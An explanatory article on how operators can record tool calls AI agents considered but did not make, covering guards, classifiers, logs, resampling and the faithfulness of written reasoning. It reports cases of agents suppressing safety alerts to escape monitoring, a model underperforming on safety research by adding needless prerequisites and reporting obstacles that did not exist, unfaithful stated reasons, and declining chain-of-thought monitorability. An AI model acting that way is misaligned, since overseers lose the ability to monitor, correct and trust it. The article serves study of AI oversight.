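# Near-miss decisions in AI agents: recording the tool calls an agent considered but did not make

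## What a near-miss decision is and where it could leave a trace

An AI agent is a language model that reads information, reasons in text and calls software tools in a loop until a task ends. Operators keep logs of these runs, which normally contain the actions the agent took. A near-miss decision is a point in a run at which the agent came close, by some stated measure, to a harmful or unauthorised action it did not take. These points matter because an agent that almost deletes a database once a week can leave the same logs as one that never comes close. Whether anyone can record the difference depends on what happened inside the agent during the near miss and how much of it left a trace that software could save.

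### The agent loop and what its log keeps

A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that to use a tool, the model writes a structured request and other software carries it out. Before a run starts, the developer gives the model a list of tools, with a name and an input format for each.

1. Software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: the instructions, the user's request and whatever has happened in the run so far.
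2. The model may generate written reasoning (also known as its chain of thought), meaning text that comes before an answer or an action.
3. The model generates a tool call. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, a call has an identifier, the name of a tool and an object with the arguments for it.
4. Software outside the model executes the call, unless something prevents it.
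5. The result enters the context and the loop starts again. It ends when the model produces a final answer or some limit cuts the run short.

Who carries out step 4 matters for logging. Developers execute most calls in their own code and can inspect each one before running it. Anthropic runs calls to a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer usually learns of those calls afterwards.

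Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) write the same loop in symbols in *AGENTBOUNDARY*. Before step t, the agent has a history h, which holds the user's instruction and every earlier thought, action and observation. The model draws a thought u and an action a from a probability distribution that depends on h. The environment then changes and returns an observation. The history gains this thought, action and observation, but not the distribution or the other actions the model could have drawn from it.

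Here is a hypothetical case, the disk-space example. A user asks an agent to free disk space on a company server. The largest item on the disk is a backup snapshot, a frozen copy of a database from the week before. It happens to be the only remaining copy of some customer records, and nobody has authorised its removal. The agent has one tool that deletes snapshots and another that lists files. It weighs deleting the snapshot, calls the listing tool instead, finds some old installation files and removes those. (The worry is not far-fetched. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, a paper on safety rules for agents, give a cruder version, in which an agent with orders to clean up temporary files runs a command that wipes the whole disk.)

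The execution log, which records the tool calls made and their results, would contain the listing call, the list of files and then the removals. The snapshot might appear as one row in the list, but nothing in the log would connect it to a deletion.

A real log could contain even less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, specify what to record when an agent executes a tool. In the April 2026 version, which OpenTelemetry marks as still in development, the type of operation is mandatory, the tool's name is recommended, and arguments and results are opt-in. Logging software should also leave out prompts and model outputs by default, because they are bulky and often sensitive. The record for a tool execution has no field for a call that did not happen. OpenTelemetry has since replaced the page with a notice,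 *Moved*, that points to a separate repository, so the current wording may differ.

Research systems show a similar pattern. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that agent logs commonly keep inputs, outputs, context and running costs, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind an action. The paper attributes this to the extra work involved, since logging software can capture inputs and outputs in passing, but someone has to deliberately expose the reasoning and attach the permission to the right action. An analyst can later reconstruct missing reasoning from the rest of the log, but the result is the analyst's inference, not something the agent emitted.

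Tool calls alone reveal little about why an agent made them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes two hypothetical runs of an agent investigating a database failure. Both runs check the same network component, one because the agent planned to go through the infrastructure layer by layer, and the other because an error message pointed to that component. The tool calls and saved state are the same in both. A log that can't distinguish between two reasons for a call the agent made also can't show why the agent decided against a call it considered.

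### Four meanings of "considered"

The claim that the agent "considered" deleting the snapshot could mean at least four things, and they leave very different traces.

The model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may have contained information about the deletion. Researchers can look for such information with an activation probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the coming action, from those numbers. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a task needs a tool before the model has generated any text. That is a much coarser property than "about to delete this snapshot". Ordinary logs don't include activations. Someone who has the model's weights and the full text of the run can recompute them, but a customer who only rents access to the model can't.

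The agent may also mention the deletion in its written reasoning: "The old snapshot is the biggest item, but someone may need it." This trace is easy to read if the operator keeps the reasoning, but the mention could be anything from a serious plan to a passing remark.

A stopped call is a more definite event, because the model issues the complete request, with the deletion tool and the snapshot's identifier, before a guard program, a permission rule or a person prevents it from running. Software outside the model receives the exact call and can save it. *AUTOSPEC*'s trace format, for instance, has separate events for before and after an action, so a stopped call could leave a "before" event with no "after". *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design in which a supervising component logs every proposal it declines, along with the condition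 the proposal would have violated.

Finally, the agent may have been likely to delete the snapshot, even though it didn't. Resampling estimates this likelihood by running the model many times from the same saved point and counting how often each action follows. If 30 of 100 reruns delete the snapshot, the agent was close to deleting it in a concrete sense, even if the original run contains no sign of this. A log of that run cannot contain the likelihood, because it is a property of the agent in that situation rather than an event in any single run.

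A case can easily fit one of these meanings but not another. The table shows four invented versions of the disk-space example, all of which end with the agent listing large files.

| Before the agent lists files | Probe predicts deletion | Reasoning names deletion | Call issued and stopped | Reruns that delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning mentions deleting the snapshot and dismisses it at once | No | Yes | No | 0 of 100 |
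| The reasoning mentions only "large files" | Yes | No | No | 30 of 100 |
| The agent issues the deletion without comment and a permission rule blocks it | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 100 |
| The probe gives a brief signal, then the reasoning turns to old installation files | Yes | No | No | 0 of 100 |

Judging by the reruns, the agent in the top row was not close to deleting anything, though its run is probably what most people picture when they hear that an agent considered a deletion. The run in the second row is the most dangerous of the four, even though its log and reasoning look harmless. The blocked call was an unlikely sample. In the bottom row, the probe may have detected a real inclination that faded, or it may have been wrong.

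The results of reruns also depend on where they start. If a rerun starts just before the reasoning, the model can write a new line of thought that ends in deletion, but nearly every rerun that starts just after the words "I will list the large files first" will list files. A statement that a call was "likely" is therefore incomplete without the starting point.

### Why there may be nothing to record

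A language model agent may choose a tool call without listing its options, scoring each and picking the best. Recording its near misses may therefore take more than saving a list of scored options.

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software around it picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model generates tool calls in the same way. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that in the Qwen3 models, the first token shows whether the model will call a tool or reply directly, because the output opens with a special marker only if the model is going to use a tool. The tool's name and arguments then follow piece by piece. This procedure never requires complete alternatives, such as "delete the snapshot" and "list large files", to exist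 side by side.

The probability of the deletion does exist as a mathematical quantity. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, with h for the history, u for the thought and a for the action, it is

P(a | h) = Σ P(u | h) × P(a | h, u)

where the sum runs over every reasoning text u that the model could have written at that point. P(a | h, u) is in turn a product of probabilities, one for each token in the call. There are far too many possible texts to go through, so nothing in the agent computes this sum during a run. The agent generates one text and acts on it. Resampling estimates the sum from outside, by drawing many texts and counting the actions that follow.

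All the danger in the disk-space example could therefore have been in reasoning the model did not write. In that case, the log of the run would still be complete, because nothing had occurred for it to record.

The opposite difficulty is that almost any call the tools permit has some probability, however small, so "the agent could have deleted the snapshot" is true of practically every run. The definition of a near-miss decision therefore requires a stated and measurable sense of closeness. A usable claim would be, for example, "at least 10 of 100 reruns started from just before the reasoning delete the snapshot". The threshold of 10 is arbitrary, and whoever chooses it should say so.

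Agents may still compare options. A model may write out two plans and argue for one, which leaves both options recorded in its text. Its activations may also carry information about several possible actions at once. But some logging tools ask the agent to fill in a field for rejected options, and an entry there does not prove that the agent had considered any alternatives before it was asked.

### Near misses, unchecked successes and good refusals

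Suppose the disk-space agent does delete the snapshot without looking for another copy, but a second copy exists and company policy allows the deletion, so no harm follows. This is an unchecked success, an executed call that proved to be permitted although the agent skipped the check that would have shown it. Some of the literature also calls this a near-miss. For example, *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an agent that cancels a flight booking without looking up its date.

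An unchecked success and a near-miss decision need different evidence. For an unchecked success, an ordinary log may be enough, since it contains the call and an auditor can search the earlier entries for the missing check. For a near-miss decision, the important call is absent from that log, so the auditor needs a near-miss record, meaning any record presented as showing unexecuted calls, whatever its source. Even a log that includes stopped calls can fail to distinguish them from executed ones. Yang and colleagues define a single yes-or-no marker for runs in which an agent "proposes or executes" a forbidden side effect. This is reasonable for counting unsafe behaviour, but it gives a blocked deletion and an executed one the same value.

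A second confusion is between calls the agent rejected for a good reason and calls it avoided by chance. In one version of the example, the agent reads a note saying that the snapshot is the only copy and decides against deleting it. In another, it never sees the note and lists files instead only because of random token sampling. The execution logs may differ by a single file read. The first agent behaved as its users would want, and raising an alarm about its run would punish good judgement. The second agent was lucky and might delete the snapshot on the next run. Naming an option in order to reject it is therefore weak evidence of a near miss, and a long list of rejected deletions could come from an unusually careful agent.

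### Faithfulness, precision and recall

Telling good judgement from luck requires some trust in the agent's account of its reasons. Faithfulness is the degree to which that account reflects what produced the decision. For written reasoning, *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes it as whether the stated reasoning reflects the model's actual computational process. An account can be fluent, sensible and consistent with the action but still unfaithful.

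*Position* (2026) describes one way to test this, which is to change the factor that the reasoning presented as decisive and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If the disk-space agent writes that it is keeping the snapshot only because someone may need it, a tester can add a message in which the owner confirms that nobody does. If the agent still avoids the deletion, it probably had another reason that it didn't state.

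The same question arises for a self-report, which is an account of options or reasons that the agent writes when asked. Vispute and Kadam, whose design has the agent fill in fields for its intent and conclusions, warn that the agent may construct a coherent story after the fact. They propose checking the self-reported tool calls against separate logs of what ran. This check can expose an agent that misstates a call it executed, but the logs contain no record to compare with a call the agent says it rejected.

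Precision and recall measure how well a near-miss record performs over many runs. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the record flags. If 40 out of 200 runs contain a real near miss, and a record flags 20 runs, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 15/20, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 15/40, or 37.5 per cent. Raising one often lowers the other. Ma and colleagues describe this trade-off for safety rules, where strict rules block harmless operations and lenient ones let unsafe behaviour through.

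Both numbers depend on how the tester defines a real near miss. For example, a program might flag any run whose reasoning mentions deleting a snapshot. If a real near miss means that the agent deletes the snapshot in at least 10 of 100 reruns, the program wrongly flags the top row of the table and fails to flag the run below it. If it means that the reasoning mentions the deletion, the program gets all four rows right.

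## Tool calls that are issued but stopped

A stopped call is the easiest kind of unexecuted call to record, because nobody has to infer from the agent's reasoning which tool it meant to use. But the call alone may not show why the agent issued it or whether it should have been stopped. A disk-space agent that misread its instructions can issue the same deletion as one trying to destroy data, and an overly strict rule can block a deletion that the owner wanted.

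### From call to verdict

A guard is any software that receives a tool call before it executes and determines what happens to it. It can let the call run, block it, or hold it until a person decides.

Some guards are ordinary code. Rabinovich and colleagues describe one called ToolGuard, which they helped build. Before deployment, language models turn the company's policy document into Python functions and attach each function to the tool it constrains. For example, when the agent tries to cancel a flight booking, the function for that tool looks up the booking and compares its timestamp with the current time. If the customer booked more than 24 hours ago and no other ground for cancellation applies, the function blocks the call and the agent receives a prompt to revise its plan.

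Other guards use a trained model to judge the call. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each tool call by the company's coding agent. The classifier allows calls it rates as safe and blocks risky ones, and a block pushes the agent towards a different approach.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) sets out a design in which the agent writes code and the system scans it for sensitive tools. If the system finds one, it pauses execution until a person approves. Operators can also configure automatic approval, so an entry marked "approved" doesn't prove that a person looked at it.

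A guard may also change the call. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. After a denial, the guard can send the agent the violated rule and a hint, or it can search for a nearby call that keeps the user's intent and provably satisfies the policy. In a customer-service benchmark with five Qwen models, unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and guarded agents executed none. The search for a nearby call doesn't involve the model, so after such a repair the execution log would show a permitted call that the agent never issued instead of the forbidden call that it did issue.

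### What a useful log entry contains

A count of denials is not much use as a near-miss record. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10 per cent of one customer's session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without hindering legitimate tasks. The figure can't support that conclusion by itself, because it would be the same whether every denial had prevented a disaster or every one had been a false alarm.

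For every guard check, *SAFECOEVO* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) stores the context, the candidate action, the verdict and the safety feedback that arrives later, which it uses to retrain the guard. A near-miss record also needs the rule that the guard applied and what the agent did next. For the disk-space example, an entry could look like this.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Exact call, before any repair | Deletion tool, with the snapshot's identifier |
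| Verdict and its source | Blocked by a permission rule; no person involved |
| Rule and guard version | "No deletion of backups without the owner's approval", version 12 |
| State at the time | Only remaining copy of some customer records; no approval on file |
| Message to the agent | "Denied: this backup needs the owner's approval" |
| What the agent did next | Listed large files and did not try the deletion again |

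The state matters because it can change within minutes. If the owner approves the deletion that afternoon, an auditor who looks up the permission a week later will conclude that the guard made a mistake. The guard can also change. Cheng and colleagues retrain theirs partway through a stream of 1,024 tasks, so the same call could get a different decision before and after retraining. When several policies match a call, the system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* applies only the one with the highest priority, so a log that stores only that policy would omit the other matches.

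What the agent does next is the best clue to whether the call was a mistake. An agent that drops the deletion after one denial is less worrying than one that tries to get the same result with another tool. *Causality Laundering* (2026) argues that existing defences mostly model the calls that ran and the data they returned. It proposes recording each denial as an event, linked to the later actions it may have influenced.

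Some guards end the whole run when they detect a problem. The guard in *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) instead returns its analysis to the agent and lets it continue. In the paper's tests, this happened an average of 0.97 times per user task with an agent built on GPT-4o and 1.41 times with one built on Qwen2.5-14B. Some tasks therefore produced more than one flagged call, so counting calls gives a different figure from counting runs.

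### What the log misses and what it mixes together

With those fields in place, a stopped call is the firmest evidence of a near miss that an operator can get. The model demonstrably generated this request, and without the guard it would have run. A sentence in the written reasoning or a signal from an activation probe would still leave open whether the agent was going to act. (The call may still have been an unlucky sample that few reruns would repeat, like the blocked deletion in the table of four invented runs.)

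The log does not include options the agent never issued. *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out that ToolGuard and similar systems intervene only once the agent proposes a guarded call. In *PolicyGuide*, software instead tracks the agent's place in a procedure and prompts the agent to complete missing steps before attempting the call. This probably improves safety, but it would also tend to shrink the log of stopped calls even though the underlying model stayed the same.

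The content of the log also depends heavily on who or what stops the calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a study of the company's own product in which researchers replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, without letting any of these commands run. Human testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts. A log built on human approvals could therefore show fewer stopped calls late in long sessions simply because the reviewers had stopped reading the prompts.

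The developer Simon Willison quotes the product's documentation, which warns that the classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or if the classifier lacks context about the environment. He also objects that protections built on AI are non-deterministic, so the same call might be allowed one time and blocked the next.

Rules written as code avoid that problem, but they can only stop what someone thought to forbid. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, let through an email containing the user's passport and card numbers. The user had named the address in the request, and the policy did not forbid sending the numbers there, so a log of stopped calls would have no entry for that email.

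Stopped calls may have very little in common. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior includes an incident in which an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative in a way the user didn't intend. If a guard had stopped those calls, the records of them could have looked the same as those from an agent with worse motives.

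### How far guards disagree about the same calls

Guard errors are easier to measure, because researchers can show the same calls to several guards. Mou and colleagues built a test set, TS-Bench, in which each item gives the guard the available tools, the user's request, the run so far and a candidate call. The guard must rate the call as if the call had not yet run. The evaluation part has 7,188 calls from recorded runs in three existing safety benchmarks.

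Every call is labelled safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, mostly by rules about tools and tasks. In runs with malicious requests from AgentHarm, for example, calls to tools that human experts identified as harmful count as unsafe. All other calls in the same run count as potentially unsafe, since a harmless search may still help with a harmful task. In AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has planted in their data, a call counts as unsafe if it serves the attacker's task and changes the environment. The researchers leave out calls that serve the attacker but change nothing. The label therefore depends partly on what happened after the call, which is not included in the guard's input.

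The AgentDojo portion has 1,220 calls, and 352 of them are unsafe. The counts below follow from the accuracy and recall that Mou and colleagues report when a "potentially unsafe" verdict counts as a flag. TS-Guard is their own model.

| Guard | Calls flagged | Correctly flagged | Unsafe calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 892 | 352 | 0 |
| TS-Guard | 379 | 315 | 37 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 110 | 77 | 275 |
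| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 19 | 6 | 346 |

If each of these guards had screened the same agent's calls, one operator's log would have contained 892 stopped calls and another's 19. GPT-4o caught every dangerous call, but about 60 per cent of its flags were false alarms. Mou and colleagues found that several guards rated harmless calls as dangerous if there was a planted instruction anywhere in the history. Qwen3Guard, which was trained to moderate text, missed nearly all the dangerous calls. TS-Guard did best by a wide margin, although the team that built it also wrote the labels.

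TS-Guard's recall on these calls also depends on the threshold, dropping from 89.5 to 52.8 per cent when "potentially unsafe" verdicts count as safe. None of the AgentDojo calls is labelled "potentially unsafe", so the drop must come from calls that the guard itself rated that way. A log should store the guard's original rating as well as the final yes or no.

### Attempts and effects

The AGENTBOUNDARY benchmark formally counts a forbidden side effect whether the agent proposes or executes it, but its published safety scores are based only on the tool calls that the agent successfully executed. Yang and colleagues have an automatic judge rate the risk of those calls from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or more passes. An agent that issues a forbidden call and is blocked could therefore score as well as one that never issues one. The evaluation code checks for unsafe proposals and unsafe executions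 separately, but the main results don't report separate rates for them.

The benchmark's more useful contribution here is to test caution and judgement separately. Each family of tasks has four versions with the same tools and roughly the same workflow. In one family, a good agent should carry out a risky-sounding request to inject a fabricated invoice into a budget log, because this happens only inside an isolated test environment. It should refuse a routine-sounding request to prepare records for an audit, because that means putting an altered amount into the company's real accounts.

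Across 17 configurations and 1,000 families, few systems came close to both staying safe on forbidden tasks and completing permitted ones. GPT-5.5 was safe on 99.5 per cent of the routine-sounding forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7 per cent of the risky-sounding permitted ones. Kimi K3 matched its safety score and completed 58.7 per cent of the permitted tasks. An uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2 per cent of the permitted tasks but was safe on only 66.4 per cent of the forbidden ones.

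An agent like GPT-5.5 in this test would probably leave a very short log of stopped calls, since it rarely attempts anything that looks risky. An operator could easily mistake that for good judgement. Guards can also make the log harder to interpret. When Yang and colleagues added GuardAgent, which generates code to check tool calls, to GPT-5.5, safety rose slightly to 99.9 per cent but completion of the permitted tasks fell to 18.2 per cent, so the guard presumably stopped some legitimate work.

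With the checks from *NOMOS* in place, a Llama agent in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace had a reported attack success rate of 10.5 per cent, although no malicious state-changing call ran. *NOMOS* attributes such gaps between reported success and actual effects to the benchmark's scoring, which counts some attacks that need no tool call, and some mere attempts, as successes. The scoring also missed some attacks that had real effects. In nine workspace cases, deletions ordered by the attacker ran but were not counted.

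*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the two by running agents in one environment that blocks prohibited calls and another that allows them. In the permissive environment, agents completed violations in 41 per cent of scenarios. In one example with a limit of $1,000 per transfer, the agent requested a single $2,000 transfer in the blocking environment, which stopped it. In the permissive environment, the agent made two $1,000 transfers. A guard that checks only the size of each transfer would log the $2,000 request but miss the two smaller transfers that get around the limit.

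### Replaying guard code on calls that went through

Guard code can also help analyze calls that nobody stopped. Rabinovich and colleagues use it to find unchecked successes in finished runs. ToolGuard does not block anything in their experiment.

To decide whether a cancellation is allowed, the guard function calls a read-only tool that returns the booking's details. Other tools may supply the same information, so the researchers define a set of equivalent lookups, RO = (ro₁, …, roₖ). A state-changing call is adequately informed if, for each lookup in its guard code, the run already includes at least one call from the corresponding set. If a call from any of these sets is missing but the run still ends in the correct database state, the run counts as an unchecked success.

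A program goes through a finished run and, at each state-changing call, runs that tool's guard code with the agent's original arguments. Whenever the guard code reaches a lookup, the program searches the earlier part of the run for that lookup or an equivalent one. If it finds neither, it flags the state-changing call.

A customer's own statement doesn't count as a check. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a patient who tells a clinic's booking assistant that they are a Gold member, which affects the price. Nearly every agent they describe accepts this without checking. That is harmless when patients are honest, and a test of only the final outcome would pass it, but anyone could claim the discount.

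The experiment used a corrected version of an airline customer-service benchmark. Six models each attempted 50 tasks four times, for 200 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with a state-changing call | Unchecked successes, as a share of those runs | Policy violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-chat | 98 | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 85 | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet4 | 116 | 12.1% | 22.0% |
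| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4% | 20.7% |

The researchers found no clear relation between the last two columns. GPT5-chat broke policy least often and had the highest rate of unchecked successes. With only six models, and between 8 and 17 unchecked successes for each, a weak relation could easily go unnoticed. Still, the result doesn't support using unchecked successes as an early warning of violations. The low figure for Qwen2.5-72b needs some care because that model attempted state changes far more often than the others, sometimes unnecessarily, which enlarges the denominator.

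Of the required checks, agents most often skipped looking up a flight's status before moving a passenger onto it. Rabinovich and colleagues added the tool for this lookup, along with one other, to the original benchmark so that agents could make every required check. They also accept other sources of the same information, such as a search that lists available flights. The finding comes from one benchmark with a small set of tools, and any mistake in the generated guard code carries over into the method's results.

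### A warning from the detector test

The rates in the table depend on the program that searches the earlier part of each run. Rabinovich and colleagues tried two versions in which a language model wrote search code in advance and two in which one read the run directly. To compare them, one author annotated about 400 runs by hand, half from an agent built on Claude-Sonnet4 and half from one built on Kimi-K2.5. Both agents had a true rate of 7 per cent, or about 14 runs each. Each cell below gives the Claude agent's result, then the Kimi agent's.

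| Detector | Apparent rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude-Sonnet4 | 7% / 7% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Code written by GPT5.1-Codex | 17% / 20% | 0.41 / 0.35 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Direct search by GPT5.1-Codex | 5% / 7% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 1.00 |
| Direct search by Claude-Sonnet4 | 7% / 10% | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 1.00 |

The code from GPT5.1-Codex often failed to find a lookup that the agent had in fact made. On the Claude agent's runs it raised about 34 flags, of which 20 were wrong. Anyone who had used this detector without annotating runs first would have reported more than twice the true rate. Checking for missed cases would not have exposed the problem, because there were none. (In a large log where real cases are rarer than 7 per cent, the same tendency to raise false alarms would hurt precision even more.)

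Direct search by Claude-Sonnet4 produced the right rate for the Claude agent, 7 per cent, but only because its errors cancelled out. About three of its 14 flags were false, and it missed about three real cases. An operator could therefore have used the overall rate, but not the flags to review individual runs.

Even the perfect score may overstate how well the detector works. The researchers chose that detector because it did best on these 400 runs, which contain only about 28 real cases. A detector that misses one case in ten would still catch all 28 about 5 per cent of the time. The paper also mentions no second annotator for these runs, so any labelling mistakes would affect all four detectors' scores.

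## Rejected actions in the written reasoning

Most options that an agent drops never become tool calls, so no guard can block them. In an ordinary run, any trace they leave is usually a sentence or two in the written reasoning. Someone has to interpret those sentences before they can serve as a near-miss record, and the text may be incomplete or misleading.

### From a passage to a record

Suppose the disk-space agent writes this before its first tool call:

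> The disk is 96 per cent full. The largest item is last week's backup snapshot, and deleting it would fix the problem in one step. But it might be the only copy of some records, and nobody has approved deleting it. Compressing the logs would help a little. Admins sometimes empty the whole temp folder in this situation, which can break running jobs. I'll list the large files first.

An analyst or a program can turn the passage into a record in four steps.

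1. Find every action that the passage names and, where possible, translate it into a tool and a target. "Deleting it" is only useful once the reader has worked out that "it" means the snapshot.
2. Decide whether the agent weighed the action or only mentioned it. One workable rule is that the agent weighed an action if the text treats it as something the agent could do now and gives at least one reason for or against it.
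3. Copy the stated reason for rejection, in the agent's own words.
4. Compare each action with the calls the agent went on to make.

| Action in the passage | Tool that could do it | Weighed or mentioned | Stated reason for rejection | Matching call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the snapshot | Snapshot deletion | Weighed | "might be the only copy"; "nobody has approved that" | None |
| Compress the logs | None | Weighed | None | None |
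| Empty the temp folder | File removal | Mentioned, as something admins do | None | None |
| List large files | File listing | Chosen | Not applicable | The next call |

The snapshot deletion is the only clear candidate for a near miss. Compressing logs could not have become a tool call because the agent has no tool for it. The temp folder is harder to classify. The passage describes what other people do, but the remark about breaking jobs could also be the agent's reason for not doing the same. Careful readers could disagree about this row, so whoever runs the extraction should write down a rule for such cases and measure how often readers applying it agree.

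Even the snapshot row doesn't show how close the agent came to deleting anything, which only reruns can estimate.

The comparison with later calls should cover the whole run, because an agent can later take an action it first rejected. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent that first decided an instruction not to post messages didn't cover automatic safety alerts, then reversed that decision and had a second agent suppress them. A program that read only the first decision would have logged suppressing the alerts as a rejected action, even though it was later carried out.

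The stated reason needs its own column because some rejections are more reassuring than others. An agent that decides not to delete the snapshot because it might be the only copy would probably make the same choice again, but one that writes "this looks like a test, so I should be careful" might not. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports a November study in which OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, this happened in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real sessions that OpenAI analysed from Codex, its coding agent. An extraction program that performs well on test runs may therefore have to handle a different mix of reasons in real sessions.

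### Options that never reach the text

The most obvious weakness of this kind of record is that it omits any action the agent considered but didn't write down. If the passage above had begun at "I'll list the large files first", the table would have only one row, even if the agent had come close to deleting the snapshot.

The best-known experiments on omission concern hints rather than rejected actions. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models test questions along with hints about the answers, then looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. A full account of the decision in these cases would mention the hint. Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in an average of 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

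These figures are now mostly of historical interest, since newer models have replaced both of those tested. They also measure how often a model acknowledges a hint that pushed it towards its answer, which is slightly different from how often it writes down an option it rejected, such as a deletion. A model could rarely acknowledge hints and still write down most of the options it rejects, or the reverse, so 25 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how many near misses the reasoning would reveal.

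Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava raised another objection in a paper at the ACL conference in July 2026. They showed that a hint can influence the written steps even if the text never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that the mention test had classed as unfaithful counted as faithful by other measures. Suppose a hint points to answer C. The model never mentions the hint, but it examines C first and most thoroughly, and finds a sound argument for it. That argument may have produced the answer, so calling the whole text unfaithful seems too harsh.

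I think this reply works as a defence of written reasoning in general but gives little help to anyone extracting near misses.

An action can be extracted only if the text names or describes it. If the agent writes "I need to free 400 gigabytes in one go", the snapshot may have influenced the plan, but a reader who doesn't know what is on the disk would find no deletion to record.

Newer models may also need less text to reach a decision. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening. In one test, models had to solve maths problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition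 student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Deciding whether to delete a snapshot presumably takes much less work than such a problem, so a model like this could weigh the deletion without writing about it.

The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the results don't show how often agents leave things out in normal use. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. That applies more to a plan to break into a server over many steps than to a single deletion.

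OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

A case from OpenAI's research shows how hard it is to interpret written reasoning that records no decision. Its researchers noticed that on safety tasks, GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16 per cent under the capabilities description. In most of the sessions that first raised concern, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, according to the OpenAI post quoted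 by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

Marcus Williams, quoted in the same article, suggests that the model may find the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them openly, and says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. If he is right, the model may not have made an explicit decision that the text could omit. The reasoning alone can't settle this, because no decision would appear in it whether the model hid one or never made one. Activation probes may help, since a model's activations sometimes carry information about a choice before the reasoning starts.

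### Reasoning that the operator never receives

An operator can also miss a rejected action that the agent did write down. Some model providers withhold the full reasoning and return only a summary, or nothing. A summary of the disk-space passage might read, "The agent checked disk usage and decided to review large files before removing anything." This is accurate but omits the snapshot, both objections to deleting it, and the remark about the temp folder.

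Summaries also make counts hard to compare over time. If the provider switches to shorter summaries, the record may contain fewer rejected deletions even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Each entry should therefore state whether it comes from full reasoning or a summary, and a run with no available reasoning needs a different label from a run in which the extraction found nothing.

Full transcripts can be very useful for investigating an incident. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, led an investigation into a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026) reports him saying that the work would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts. An operator who receives only summaries would lack that evidence.

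### Reasons that did not drive the decision

A passage can correctly name the action an agent rejected and still give a false reason for rejecting it. Anthropic's researchers saw something similar in a further experiment, in which they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often made up arguments for the wrong answer instead of writing that they were taking a shortcut. This goes beyond omission because it leaves the reader with a false belief about why the model chose that answer.

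In the disk-space example, the agent writes that nobody has approved the deletion, but it may have avoided the deletion tool because that tool had returned an error earlier in the run. An auditor who believes the stated reason would conclude that the agent respects approval rules, and might give it more freedom. If the tool were working again the next day, the agent could then make the deletion without approval.

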